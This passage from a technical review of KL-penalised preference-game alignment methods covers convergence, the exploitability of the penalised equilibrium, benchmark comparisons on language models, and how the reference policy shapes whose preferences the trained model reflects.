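| 8 | 0.004, 0.868, 0.129 | 0.459, 0.238, 0.303 |
| 10 | 0.038, 0.954, 0.007 | 0.525, 0.210, 0.265 |

With the penalty, the policy spirals in toward π*, which is (0.506, 0.192, 0.302). Without it, the policy spirals outward, and more steps won't help. Let ν be the Nash policy, which gives each response probability 1/3 and wins exactly half the time against everything. One step then changes KL(ν‖π) by

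log Σ π(y) exp(η[P(y ≻ π) − 1/2])

By Jensen's inequality, this is at least η times the average of P(y ≻ π) − 1/2 under π. That average is zero, because a policy beats itself half the time. So no step brings the policy closer to ν, and over these ten steps the divergence rises from 0.24 to 1.64.

An equal mixture of all eleven policies from the run does much better than the final policy alone. The best rival beats the mixture 55% of the time and the final policy 78% of the time. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) traces this pattern to two earlier results. Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire showed in 1999 that the average play does as well as an equilibrium, and James Bailey and Georgios Piliouras showed in 2018 that the latest policy diverges.

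For a small game, one can use the average policy. For a language model, averaging means storing many copies of the network and picking one at random for each prompt, so developers want the latest policy to converge by itself (last-iterate convergence). Theoretical guarantees don't always cover that policy. In *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) prove a guarantee for the equal mixture of all policies from training, but their algorithm returns only the last one.

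### Two methods whose latest policy converges

Munos and colleagues get last-iterate convergence by pulling the policy toward μ before every step. Their method, Nash-MD (for mirror descent), first forms a mixture of the current policy and the reference policy:

π_mix(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) μ(y)^(ητ)

It then takes a step from this mixture, using win rates against the mixture:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_mix(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_mix))

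Only the current policy and μ are needed, so there are no old copies to store. Munos and colleagues prove that each step satisfies

KL(π*‖π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π*‖π_t) + 2η²

At each step, the pull toward μ removes a fraction ητ of the remaining divergence, and the finite step size adds an error of at most 2η². Larger steps shrink the divergence faster but add more error, so the step size has to fall over time. With η = 2/(τ(t+2)) at step t, the divergence after T steps is at most 8/(τ²(T+1)). Guaranteeing a divergence below 0.01 therefore takes 80,000 steps at τ = 0.1 and 12.5 million at τ = 0.008, though these are worst-case figures and fewer steps may be enough. The bound doesn't depend on the smallest probability under μ, which would be extremely small for a language model.

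Magnetic mirror descent, from Sokota and colleagues, uses two KL terms. At each step the new policy maximizes

Σ π(y) P(y ≻ π_t) − τKL(π‖μ) − (1/η)KL(π‖π_t)

The term with μ determines the final policy. The term with π_t only limits the size of each step, and it vanishes once the policy stops changing. The solution is the small-step update from the earlier discussion of Bayesian updating.

If η is at most τ/L², where L is the largest payoff in absolute value, the remaining error shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + ητ at every step. This linear convergence is eventually faster than any rate like 1/T. In the three-response cycle, with payoffs measured from one half, L is 0.3. At τ = 0.1 the largest step size allowed is about 1.1, and cutting the error by a factor of 1,000 takes at most about 66 steps. The step size of 5 in the table is larger than the proof allows, but it works here. At τ =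 0.01 the same reduction could take about 6,200 steps, because the bound grows roughly as 1/τ², and at τ = 0 the guarantee disappears.

An algorithm can also stop the cycling without a penalty. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* proves linear convergence for optimistic multiplicative weights, which extrapolates the next set of win rates from the last two. However, the guarantee requires an equilibrium that gives every response positive probability. Every response must then win exactly half the time against that equilibrium, which can't be true if some responses are gibberish.

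### How exploitable the penalized equilibrium is

A policy's exploitability is how far the best rival's win rate against it exceeds one half when the rival is not penalized. Holeček and Lisý (2026) note in *NashDreamer* that magnetic mirror descent with a fixed reference is guaranteed to reach only a quantal response equilibrium, so its exploitability stays above zero however long it runs.

π* has zero exploitability in only one case, when the reference policy μ was already a Nash equilibrium that every response ties with. A policy wins half the time on average against itself, so if no response beats π* more than half the time, every response must win exactly half. The equilibrium formula then gives π* = μ.

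The penalized equilibrium π* can even be more exploitable than the reference policy μ. In the three-response cycle, always answering C beats μ 59.0% of the time, but it beats π* 61.1% of the time at τ = 1 and 59.4% at τ = 0.1. Exploitability falls substantially only at weaker penalties, to 1 percentage point at τ = 0.01.

A very small τ takes extra steps and can also require far more data. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies training in which the policy generates the responses that judges compare. It shows that the performance lost while learning can grow exponentially in 1/τ for standard iterative methods. These methods explore only by sampling from the current policy, which may not be enough to discover good responses. Nan and colleagues add deliberate exploration. A version that uses additional oracles (subroutines the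 theory assumes are available) has a total loss that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

### Moving the reference policy

Wang and colleagues avoid needing a tiny τ by changing μ. They solve the penalized game, make its equilibrium the new reference, solve the game again with the same τ, and repeat. DeepNash, the Stratego program, used the same idea.

The divergence of the nearest Nash equilibrium from the policy provably falls with every change of reference until the policy reaches a Nash equilibrium. In the three-response cycle at τ = 0.1, this divergence is 0.241 for μ and 0.078, 0.019 and 0.005 for the three regularized equilibria that follow. The best rival's win rate against these equilibria is 59.4%, 52.5% and 52.4%, so exploitability falls less smoothly than the divergence.

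Wang and colleagues prove a linear convergence rate for solving each penalized game. They also prove that the sequence converges across changes of reference, but not how fast. In this example, once the distance to the Nash policy is small, it roughly halves with each change of reference, though the theorem does not guarantee this for other games.

Their practical version also differs from the one they analyze, so the convergence proof doesn't cover it. To save memory, they use a single frozen copy of the policy as both the reference and the rival, and replace it at intervals. If they trained to completion between replacements, the result would be the best reply to the frozen copy, which is the same as one step of penalty-free self-play with step size 1/τ. At τ = 0.2, this would reproduce the middle column of the earlier table, which spirals outward. Their experiments used only three or four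 replacements, which may be too few for this to matter.

Moving the reference makes sense if the penalty is a computational device that stabilizes each stage without affecting the final answer. It makes much less sense on the other views. In the surgeon prompt, the surgeon is a man nine times as often as a woman under μ. If judges prefer the version with a woman 52% of the time and τ = 0.1, each change of reference multiplies that version's odds by 1.22. The two versions are about equally common after 11 changes, and the surgeon is a woman 98% of the time after 30. This may look like progress if the prior was a stereotype, but the same process would remove useful variety just as thoroughly on the basis of a 52% majority.

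Some of the prior survives. If judges like both versions equally, the 9-to-1 ratio never changes. With a moving reference, μ can still determine which of several equally good equilibria is reached, as it did in Leal's experiments, but it no longer weakens any preference that the model captures.

Moving the reference makes the policy much less conservative. Suppose the harmful response has a probability of one in a million under the initial μ, and the preference model wrongly predicts that it beats every alternative with probability 0.6. With a fixed μ and τ = 0.1, its probability stays below three in a million. With a moving reference, its odds grow by a factor of 2.7 at every change, and after 14 changes it is more common than all other responses combined. A developer who worries about errors in the preference model should therefore keep μ fixed, or stop moving it early and treat the number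 of moves as another safety setting.

### Keeping μ and adding a second anchor

A moving reference can also help with computation without replacing the original one. At each stage of the method in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, both players have the usual penalty τKL(π‖μ) plus a second penalty, sKL(π‖π_k), where π_k is the policy from the previous stage. Together, the penalties are equivalent to a single penalty of strength τ + s toward a mixture of μ and π_k, so each stage is a strongly penalized game, which is easier to solve. Once the policy stops changing from stage to stage, the second penalty has no effect, and the policy is π* for the original μ and τ.

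The motivation is that the convergence proofs for Nash-MD and magnetic mirror descent treat each response's probability as a number that can be set directly, whereas training a neural network changes many probabilities at once. For plain self-play with networks, the paper proves convergence only when the penalty is strong enough, and it leaves open whether that condition is necessary. With the second anchor, the proof works for any positive τ. In the paper's experiments, methods without the second anchor did not improve steadily.

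If s is ten times τ, the ratio in one of the paper's experiments, the proof guarantees that the divergence from π* shrinks by about 5% per stage, apart from errors in solving each stage. Nash Prox, the version for language models, uses a running average of the network's recent weights as its second anchor and has no separate stages.

Separating the training anchor from the penalty toward μ is the clearest answer to the complaint that a penalty is only there to make training work. The anchor disappears from the solution, while the penalty stays because the developer wants it there. The developer can then choose τ based on safety or prior knowledge, without needing to make it large enough to stabilize training.

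### Tests on language models

Munos and colleagues trained models to summarize posts and used a larger model, PaLM 2 Large, to compare the summaries. They varied a mixing parameter, β, which controls how much the rival used in training resembles μ. The rival is proportional to π^(1−β) μ^β, so β = 0 is self-play and β = 1 is training against μ alone. The penalty strength is a separate parameter and was the same for all of these policies.

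| Mixing parameter β | Win rate against μ | Against self-play | Against reward-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 98.3% | 50.0% | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.2% | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 98.9% | 50.4% | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 98.7% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 49.9% | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 98.2% | 45.1% | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 96.5% | 31.0% | 28.4% |
| 1 (only μ as rival) | 94.3% | 21.1% | 14.8% |

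Training mostly against μ clearly hurts. The benefit of a little mixing is less certain, since β = 0.25 does barely better than self-play while the settings on either side of it do much better. That looks like variation between training runs. Munos and colleagues did not tune each method and say they weren't trying to show that one was superior. Training with a fixed β above zero also doesn't aim exactly at π*, because the policy becomes a best reply to the mixture instead of to itself. At β = 1 in the three-response cycle, for example, it would answer A 78% of the time instead of 51%. The table is therefore evidence about which opponent to train against, and can't show whether to keep the penalty.

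Zhang and colleagues tested the penalty toward μ by training a model based on Llama 3 8B for three rounds with and without it, using automated preference labels. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answers to 805 questions with its own, and the length-controlled win rate corrects for its bias toward long answers. Arena-Hard has 500 technical questions, and MT-Bench has 80 questions, with answers scored from 1 to 10.

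| Source of labels | Penalty | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | No | 35.4% | 33.6% | 8.10 |
| Reward model | Yes | 37.6% | 34.7% | 8.27 |
| Preference model | No | 41.6% | 36.5% | 8.31 |
| Preference model | Yes | 42.6% | 37.8% | 8.43 |

Zhang and colleagues call this a clear margin, which seems too strong. A win rate near 40% on 805 questions has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so differences of 1 to 2 points could easily be noise. All six comparisons favor the penalty, but they come from only two pairs of trained models.

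Three rounds is also a short test. Both versions started from μ and limited how far the policy could move in each round, so even the version without a penalty was partly kept near μ. Neither Zhang and colleagues' penalized method nor SPPO, a self-play method with no penalty toward μ, damaged general abilities overall in so few rounds. The penalized method averaged 60.0 on six academic benchmarks and SPPO averaged 59.5, compared with 55.5 for the model before training with either method. These averages therefore give little support to Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that the penalty protects general abilities such as reasoning.

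These absolute scores are dated, since models and judges have changed a great deal since 2024. The effect was larger in a more recent comparison. *RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) added several penalties to SPPO and trained Mistral 7B for three rounds, using a small preference model with 0.4 billion parameters. Its reverse KL is the usual penalty, KL(π‖μ), and its forward KL is KL(μ‖π). Self-BLEU measures how much a model's different answers to the same prompt overlap, so lower scores mean more variety.

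| Penalty | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 0.758 |
| Chi-squared | 30.0% | 0.739 |
| KL(π‖μ) | 34.2% | 0.691 |
| KL(π‖μ) and KL(μ‖π) | 35.4% | 0.714 |

More training did not close the gap. Without a penalty, the win rate began to fall after the third round and never exceeded 29.2% in nine rounds. Tang and colleagues suspect over-optimization, which is plausible with such a small preference model. The usual penalty also produced the most varied answers, as expected if μ contains several good ways to respond and self-play tends to settle on one.

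The comparison slightly favors the penalty, because Tang and colleagues tuned its strength but ran SPPO with its default settings. The gain was also smaller for other models, from 38.8% to 43.7% for a Llama model and from 50.5% to 51.8% for a Gemma model. When they trained the Llama model with an 8-billion-parameter preference model, they reported an improvement of only 0.44 points. If that figure is the penalty's gain over SPPO, it supports conservatism as the reason the penalty helps, since a better preference model makes fewer errors to guard against.

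In a comparison on Gemma 3 4B, with Gemma 3 27B as the judge, Nash Prox beat the initial model 94.3% of the time, online DPO 53.4% and online IPO 56.3%, with margins of error of at most 1.7 points. Online IPO generates pairs of responses from the current policy and fits the difference in their log-ratios to the judge's choice. Calandriello and colleagues proved that its solution is π* and that, on average, its updates are the same as those of penalized self-play. Two policies that both reached π* with the same τ would tie. If the Nash Prox and online IPO runs used the same τ, then at least one of them stopped well short of π*, and the 6-point gap reflects differences in optimization more than which equilibrium is better.

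### Better, shorter or safer?

Response length is the easiest alternative explanation to check, and the evidence on how the penalty affects it is inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues credit the penalty with helping to control length. Tang and colleagues found that responses grew longer as the KL(π‖μ) penalty grew stronger, while KL(μ‖π) made them shorter. Their best policy's responses averaged 2,286 characters, compared with 2,163 without a penalty and 1,676 for the original model. The penalties raised the ordinary win rate by 7.3 points and the length-controlled win rate by 6.9, so length explains little of the gain.

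Safety is harder to separate from preference. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on prompts from two safety datasets, updating the reference policy between rounds. On one dataset, the score from a model that rates harmfulness fell from 6.37 for the original policy to −11.38 for the final one, where lower is safer. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o, the final policy's answers won 79.5% of the time and the original's 9.6%, with the rest tied. This is strong evidence that the text became safer, but not that the policy came closer to people's overall preferences, which also cover usefulness. When they trained Llama 3 8B on general prompts instead, the average on six harder benchmarks rose only from 33.2 to 34.0 over four rounds.

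Wang and colleagues also report that a moving reference clearly beat a fixed one, and they take this to confirm that the original equilibrium is the better target. But with the same τ, a moving reference can let the policy get much further from μ. The fixed reference may have lost only because its penalty was too strong for this task. A fairer test would compare the moving reference with a weaker fixed penalty that allows the same divergence from μ.

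Even a fair benchmark comparison would not measure protection against the strongest rival, which is the main theoretical reason for removing the penalty. AlpacaEval compares every policy with one fixed opponent, and the ranking can depend on which opponent is used. In the three-response cycle, π* at τ = 0.1 wins 53.3% of the time against an opponent that always answers A, while the Nash policy wins 50%, so a benchmark with that opponent would rank the penalized policy higher. If the opponent always answered C, the penalized policy would win only 40.6% of the time and rank lower. To measure exploitability, researchers would have to train a new rival against each finished policy and have people, not the preference model used in training, judge which responses are better.

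## Whose preferences does the equilibrium express?

The best reason to say that an unpenalized equilibrium expresses the judges' preferences is that it wins at least half the time against every rival. The KL penalty weakens this guarantee. The penalized game is constant-sum and treats both players alike, so π* has a penalized payoff of at least 1/2 against any rival π. With the payoff that Munos and colleagues define, this means

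P(π* ≻ π) − τKL(π*‖μ) + τKL(π‖μ) ≥ 1/2

and therefore

P(π* ≻ π) ≥ 1/2 + τKL(π*‖μ) − τKL(π‖μ)

So π* still wins at least half the time against any rival that is no farther from μ than π* is. Against more distant rivals, the guaranteed win rate falls linearly with their divergence from μ. In the three-response cycle at τ = 0.1, π* has a divergence of 0.162 and a rival that always answers C has a divergence of 2.303. The guaranteed win rate is 0.5 + 0.016 − 0.230 = 0.286, and the actual win rate is 0.406.

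The difference is exactly τKL(π‖π*) by the best-reply formula, which for this rival is 0.1 × log(1/0.302), or 0.120. The bound is therefore loosest for rivals whose responses are rare under π*.

A language model's rivals can be very far from μ. Suppose a rival always gives the same 100-token answer, and μ gives each token a probability of one half. Its divergence from μ is then 69, and at τ = 0.008 the bound falls by 0.55, so nothing is guaranteed unless π* is also far from μ. A rival that gives the same answer in many different wordings is closer to μ, so the guarantee against it is stronger.

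### Three types of judge

A win rate is also an average over judges, who may disagree. Munos and colleagues use the population of three types described earlier to argue that an equilibrium reflects such disagreement better than reward maximization does. Suppose the judges are comparing drink suggestions, and one type prefers coffee to tea, one tea to juice, and one juice to coffee. If the groups are the same size, coffee beats tea, tea beats juice, and juice beats coffee, each with probability 2/3. The unpenalized equilibrium policy then suggests each drink a third of the time.

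These shares are even, but they don't track how many people favor each drink. If the coffee-over-tea group shrinks to 30%, juice's share falls to 30% even though more people now favor it, and coffee's share rises even though fewer people do. This is because each drink's share is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes population-proportional alignment as an alternative to both reward maximization and the preference game.

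Now return to equal groups and add a reference policy that suggests tea 80% of the time.

| Policy | Tea | Coffee | Juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy μ | 80.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| π* at τ = 0.1 | 63.3% | 30.0% | 6.7% |
| π* at τ = 0.01 | 33.8% | 37.2% | 29.0% |
| No penalty | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

At τ = 0.1, juice is even rarer than under μ, because it usually loses to tea and the penalty keeps tea common. This policy wins exactly half the time overall against the even mixture, so the overall win rate doesn't show that μ has favored the tea-over-juice judges. They prefer the policy 59% of the time, while the juice-over-coffee judges prefer it 46% of the time and the coffee-over-tea judges 44%.

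Changing only μ shows whether the spread comes from the judges or from μ. If μ put 80% of its probability on coffee instead of tea, tea's share would fall from 63% to 7% at τ = 0.1, but only from 34% to 29% at τ = 0.01. So the shares depend mostly on μ at the stronger penalty and mostly on the judges at the weaker one. Which of the two dominates depends on the size of the winning margins relative to τ. If the margins were a tenth as large, the policy at τ = 0.01 would be the one in the table's second row.

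If 51% of judges prefer X to Y, the unpenalized equilibrium, which depends only on their preferences, always gives X. With an even μ and τ = 0.1, the policy gives Y 47.5% of the time. The penalty keeps the minority's choice this likely only because μ already gave Y half the probability.

### Between two voting rules

Both training methods correspond to known rules from social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that the unpenalized equilibrium is a maximal lottery, a randomized voting rule that Germain Kreweras introduced and Peter Fishburn later developed. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* cites a 2020 proof that this is the only probabilistic voting rule satisfying Kenneth Arrow's axioms. It also reports an experiment in which a language model trained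 on cyclic preferences over three colors ended up giving each color about 33% of the time.

Reward-based training corresponds to the Borda count, which scores a response by how often it beats a randomly drawn alternative. Halpern and colleagues show that with unlimited data and no restrictions on the scores, Bradley–Terry rewards rank responses in the same order as the Borda count.

The KL-anchored equilibrium lies between the two. When τ is large, π* is close to μ, and the equilibrium formula is approximately

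π*(y) ≈ μ(y) [1 + (P(y ≻ μ) − 1/2)/τ]

P(y ≻ μ) is the Borda score of y when the alternatives come from μ. When the KL penalty is strong, the equilibrium π* therefore favors the same responses as reward training on comparisons sampled from μ. As τ falls to zero, π* approaches a maximal lottery.

This is why the KL penalty can break Condorcet consistency, the requirement that a response that beats every other (a Condorcet winner) be the only one given. The unpenalized equilibrium meets this requirement, but the Borda count does not. Suppose W beats both Y and Z 51% of the time, Y beats Z 99% of the time, and μ gives W, Y and Z probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. At τ = 0.1, π* gives W 30% of the time and Y 55%, although W beats Y and the two are equally likely under μ. Y gains more because it almost always beats Z, which μ made common. At τ = 0.01, π* gives W 73% of the time and Y 27%.

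A weaker property does hold at every τ. Averaging the equilibrium formula over π* to eliminate Z gives

log[π*(y)/μ(y)] = [P(y ≻ π*) − 1/2]/τ + KL(π*‖μ)

A Condorcet winner beats π* at least half the time, so neither term on the right is negative, and the winner is at least as probable under π* as under μ. Similarly, if judges have consistent rankings and unanimously prefer one response to another, the preferred response has the higher win rate against any policy, so the ratio of its probability to the other's is always higher under π* than under μ.

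In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) use functions of the win probability as payoffs and examine which ones preserve these properties when there is no penalty. Condorcet consistency holds if every losing matchup has a lower payoff than a tie and no winning matchup does. Smith consistency means that the policy gives only responses from the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it. If the function is continuous at 1/2, this also requires the two players' payoffs to add up to a constant. They note that several preference models used in practice do not guarantee this.

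Their conditions mean that a preference model can misjudge the size of every majority and still lead to the right winner, as long as it gets the direction of each one right. A positive τ removes this robustness. Suppose 51% of judges prefer X to Y but the model estimates 60%. Without a penalty, the policy always gives X in both cases. If μ is split evenly between X and Y and τ = 0.1, the error raises X's share from 52.5% to 73%. Neither form of consistency holds exactly at a positive τ, because every response with positive probability under μ also has positive probability under π*.

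That remaining probability can be useful if a model offers several answers and the user chooses among them. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) shows that some policies giving k answers achieve a rate of k/(k+1), which approaches 1 as k grows. The paper also shows that sampling the Nash policy repeatedly doesn't meet its standard of universal alignment. If 51% of people prefer X to Y, the Nash policy offers X every time. In the penalized version with an even μ and τ = 0.1, ten samples almost always include both X and Y.

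### Copies and paraphrases

Language models can word the same answer in many ways, so a voting rule for them should not favor answers that have more wordings. Halpern and colleagues note that exact copies don't affect a maximal lottery, but near-copies can, no matter how similar they are.

The penalized equilibrium also passes the test for exact copies if μ divides an answer's probability among them. All the copies have the same win rate, so their combined probability is what a single version would have had. The economists' version fails the test because its μ is uniform. If judges like two answers equally, but one can be worded in 99 ways and the other in only one, the policy gives the first answer 99% of the time.

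The penalty also makes near-copies less of a problem, because π* changes continuously with the preferences. Suppose one wording beats another 50.1% of the time and the two do equally well against everything else. An unpenalized equilibrium gives the losing wording zero probability, but at τ = 0.1 the preference changes the odds between them by at most about 1%.

### How satisfied people are on average

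Comparisons record which response people prefer, but not how strongly they prefer it. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how much this missing information can lower average utility. They give every user a utility between 0 and 1 for each response and assume that users make logit choices with precision b. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the policy it produces.

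For the preference game, they prove that distortion is at most

(b/2) × (1 + exp(−b)) / (1 − exp(−b))

The distortion is at most about 1.08 at b = 1 and 2.53 at b = 5, so the policy achieves at least 92% and 39% of the best average utility, respectively. No method can guarantee less distortion when each user makes only one comparison and there are many responses.

The result holds at every penalty strength if we compare π* only with policies no farther from μ than π* is. By the win guarantee above, π* wins at least half the time against the policy within that distance that has the highest average utility. Win rates limit how far apart average utilities can be, so the average utility of π* cannot be much lower.

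Reward-based training has no such protection. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with a KL limit in which its distortion grows exponentially in b. Most users like response Z best and slightly prefer X to Y, but a tiny minority loves Y. Nearly all the comparisons involve Z, and these lead the reward model to score Y above X. Because μ almost never gives Z, the KL limit leaves the policy only X and Y, and it gives Y. The example requires comparisons drawn from a distribution very different from μ, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the two distributions are the same.

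The guarantee for the preference game can also be trivial. Suppose a minority has a utility of 1 for one response, everyone else slightly prefers all the others, and the groups are sized so that every pair of responses ties. Then π* equals μ at every positive τ. The only policy no farther from μ than π* is μ itself, so the theorem reduces to a comparison of μ with itself. This guarantee doesn't help the minority if μ rarely gives the response they want.

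### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, object to the reference policy for this kind of reason. In KL-penalized reward training, the odds between two responses equal their odds under μ multiplied by a factor that depends on the reward. Suppose people prefer apples to oranges by 70% to 30%, the reward model matches this exactly, and μ favors oranges by 90% to 10%. At τ = 1, the trained policy chooses apples only 21% of the time. If μ gives a response zero probability, the trained policy does too, whatever the reward. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme case preference collapse and show that replacing KL with another f-divergence (a family that includes chi-squared) doesn't remove the bias.

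They want the policy to match people's preferences instead, giving each response a probability proportional to exp(r(y)). In the example, it would choose apples 70% of the time. They prove that an entropy bonus with a weight of exactly 1 produces this policy.

When they tried this on OPT-1.3B, a small language model, the text became unreadable. Its perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the text is to the model, was 2,344, compared with about 7 for ordinary KL-penalized training. They suspected the enormous number of meaningless strings caused this. Their practical version therefore uses the entropy bonus only for responses that are likely enough under μ and keeps the KL penalty for the rest.

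To test it, they sampled pairs of responses and measured how far the model's relative probabilities were from the reward model's preferences. Their method reduced this divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

The improvement on this measure doesn't show that minority opinions became more common. In the best OPT run, responses were about twice as long as with the KL penalty, and their entropy was slightly lower (1.71 against 1.85). The measure also compares individual texts, and a long answer can be far less likely than a short one even if both express the same opinion. Xiao and colleagues found that μ often favored one text in a pair almost completely, and suggest that length may be why, since longer texts have much lower probabilities. Finding out whether an opinion has disappeared would require adding up the probabilities of all the texts that express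 it.

### What carries over to equilibria

Xiao and colleagues proved their results for reward maximization. The influence of μ carries over directly, because the equilibrium formula has the same form. With two responses, if a share p of judges prefers the first, the equilibrium odds in its favor are

[μ(1)/μ(2)] × exp((p − 1/2)/τ)

At τ = 1, the apples example gives an even worse result. The win-rate advantage is only 0.2, so the policy chooses apples 12% of the time. A response with zero probability under μ also has zero probability under the policy.

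The entropy remedy doesn't carry over exactly. With an even μ, τ = 0.25 turns a 60% preference into 59.9% but a 90% preference into 83%. Matching the 90% preference would require τ = 0.18, so no single penalty strength matches the preferences on every prompt.

Shi and colleagues prove a more general impossibility result for games without a penalty. If a payoff depends smoothly on the ratio of two responses' target probabilities and doesn't depend on the number of responses, it can't make the target policy the unique equilibrium for every possible target.

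Exact matching is possible in a game with an entropy penalty, which this theorem does not cover. If the payoff is the log-odds, log[P(y ≻ y')/P(y' ≻ y)], then under Bradley–Terry it equals r(y) − r(y'). With a uniform μ and τ = 1, the equilibrium is then proportional to exp(r(y)), which is the target. But this requires the uniform reference that produced unreadable text. It also gives an answer more total probability if it can be worded in more ways, because each wording receives its own share.

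### What comparisons leave out

The best defense of μ is that judges' comparisons leave out much of what a good response needs. Xiao and colleagues tried to remove μ's influence but had to bring it back to get readable text. Their judges had never compared most meaningless strings, so the reward model had no good basis for scoring them.

Comparisons also leave out how strongly people feel. Halpern and colleagues point out that if each judge makes only one comparison, a population that is indifferent between two responses looks the same as one split evenly between people with strong opposing views. Both populations give a win rate of 1/2, so in either case π* keeps the ratio of the two responses' probabilities from μ. Under some conditions, two comparisons per judge are enough to distinguish these populations, but the preference game uses only the combined win rates.

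Something has to settle such ties, and μ is a sensible choice when they concern wording. The case for using it on disputed opinions is much weaker, because how often a view appears in pretraining text depends on who writes and how much, as well as on how many people hold it. Munos and colleagues justify staying near μ on grounds of accuracy and safety, but neither reason implies that μ represents the population fairly.

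A developer could separate the two roles. For a disputed question, the developer could group responses by the position they take, choose a total probability for each position, and keep μ's relative probabilities within each group. With equal totals in the surgeon story, the new reference would make the surgeon a man or a woman equally often while keeping the language model's prose. If judges liked both versions equally, π* would keep the even split at every τ. But someone would have to decide which responses take the same position and how much weight each position deserves, and the judges' comparisons don't determine either choice.
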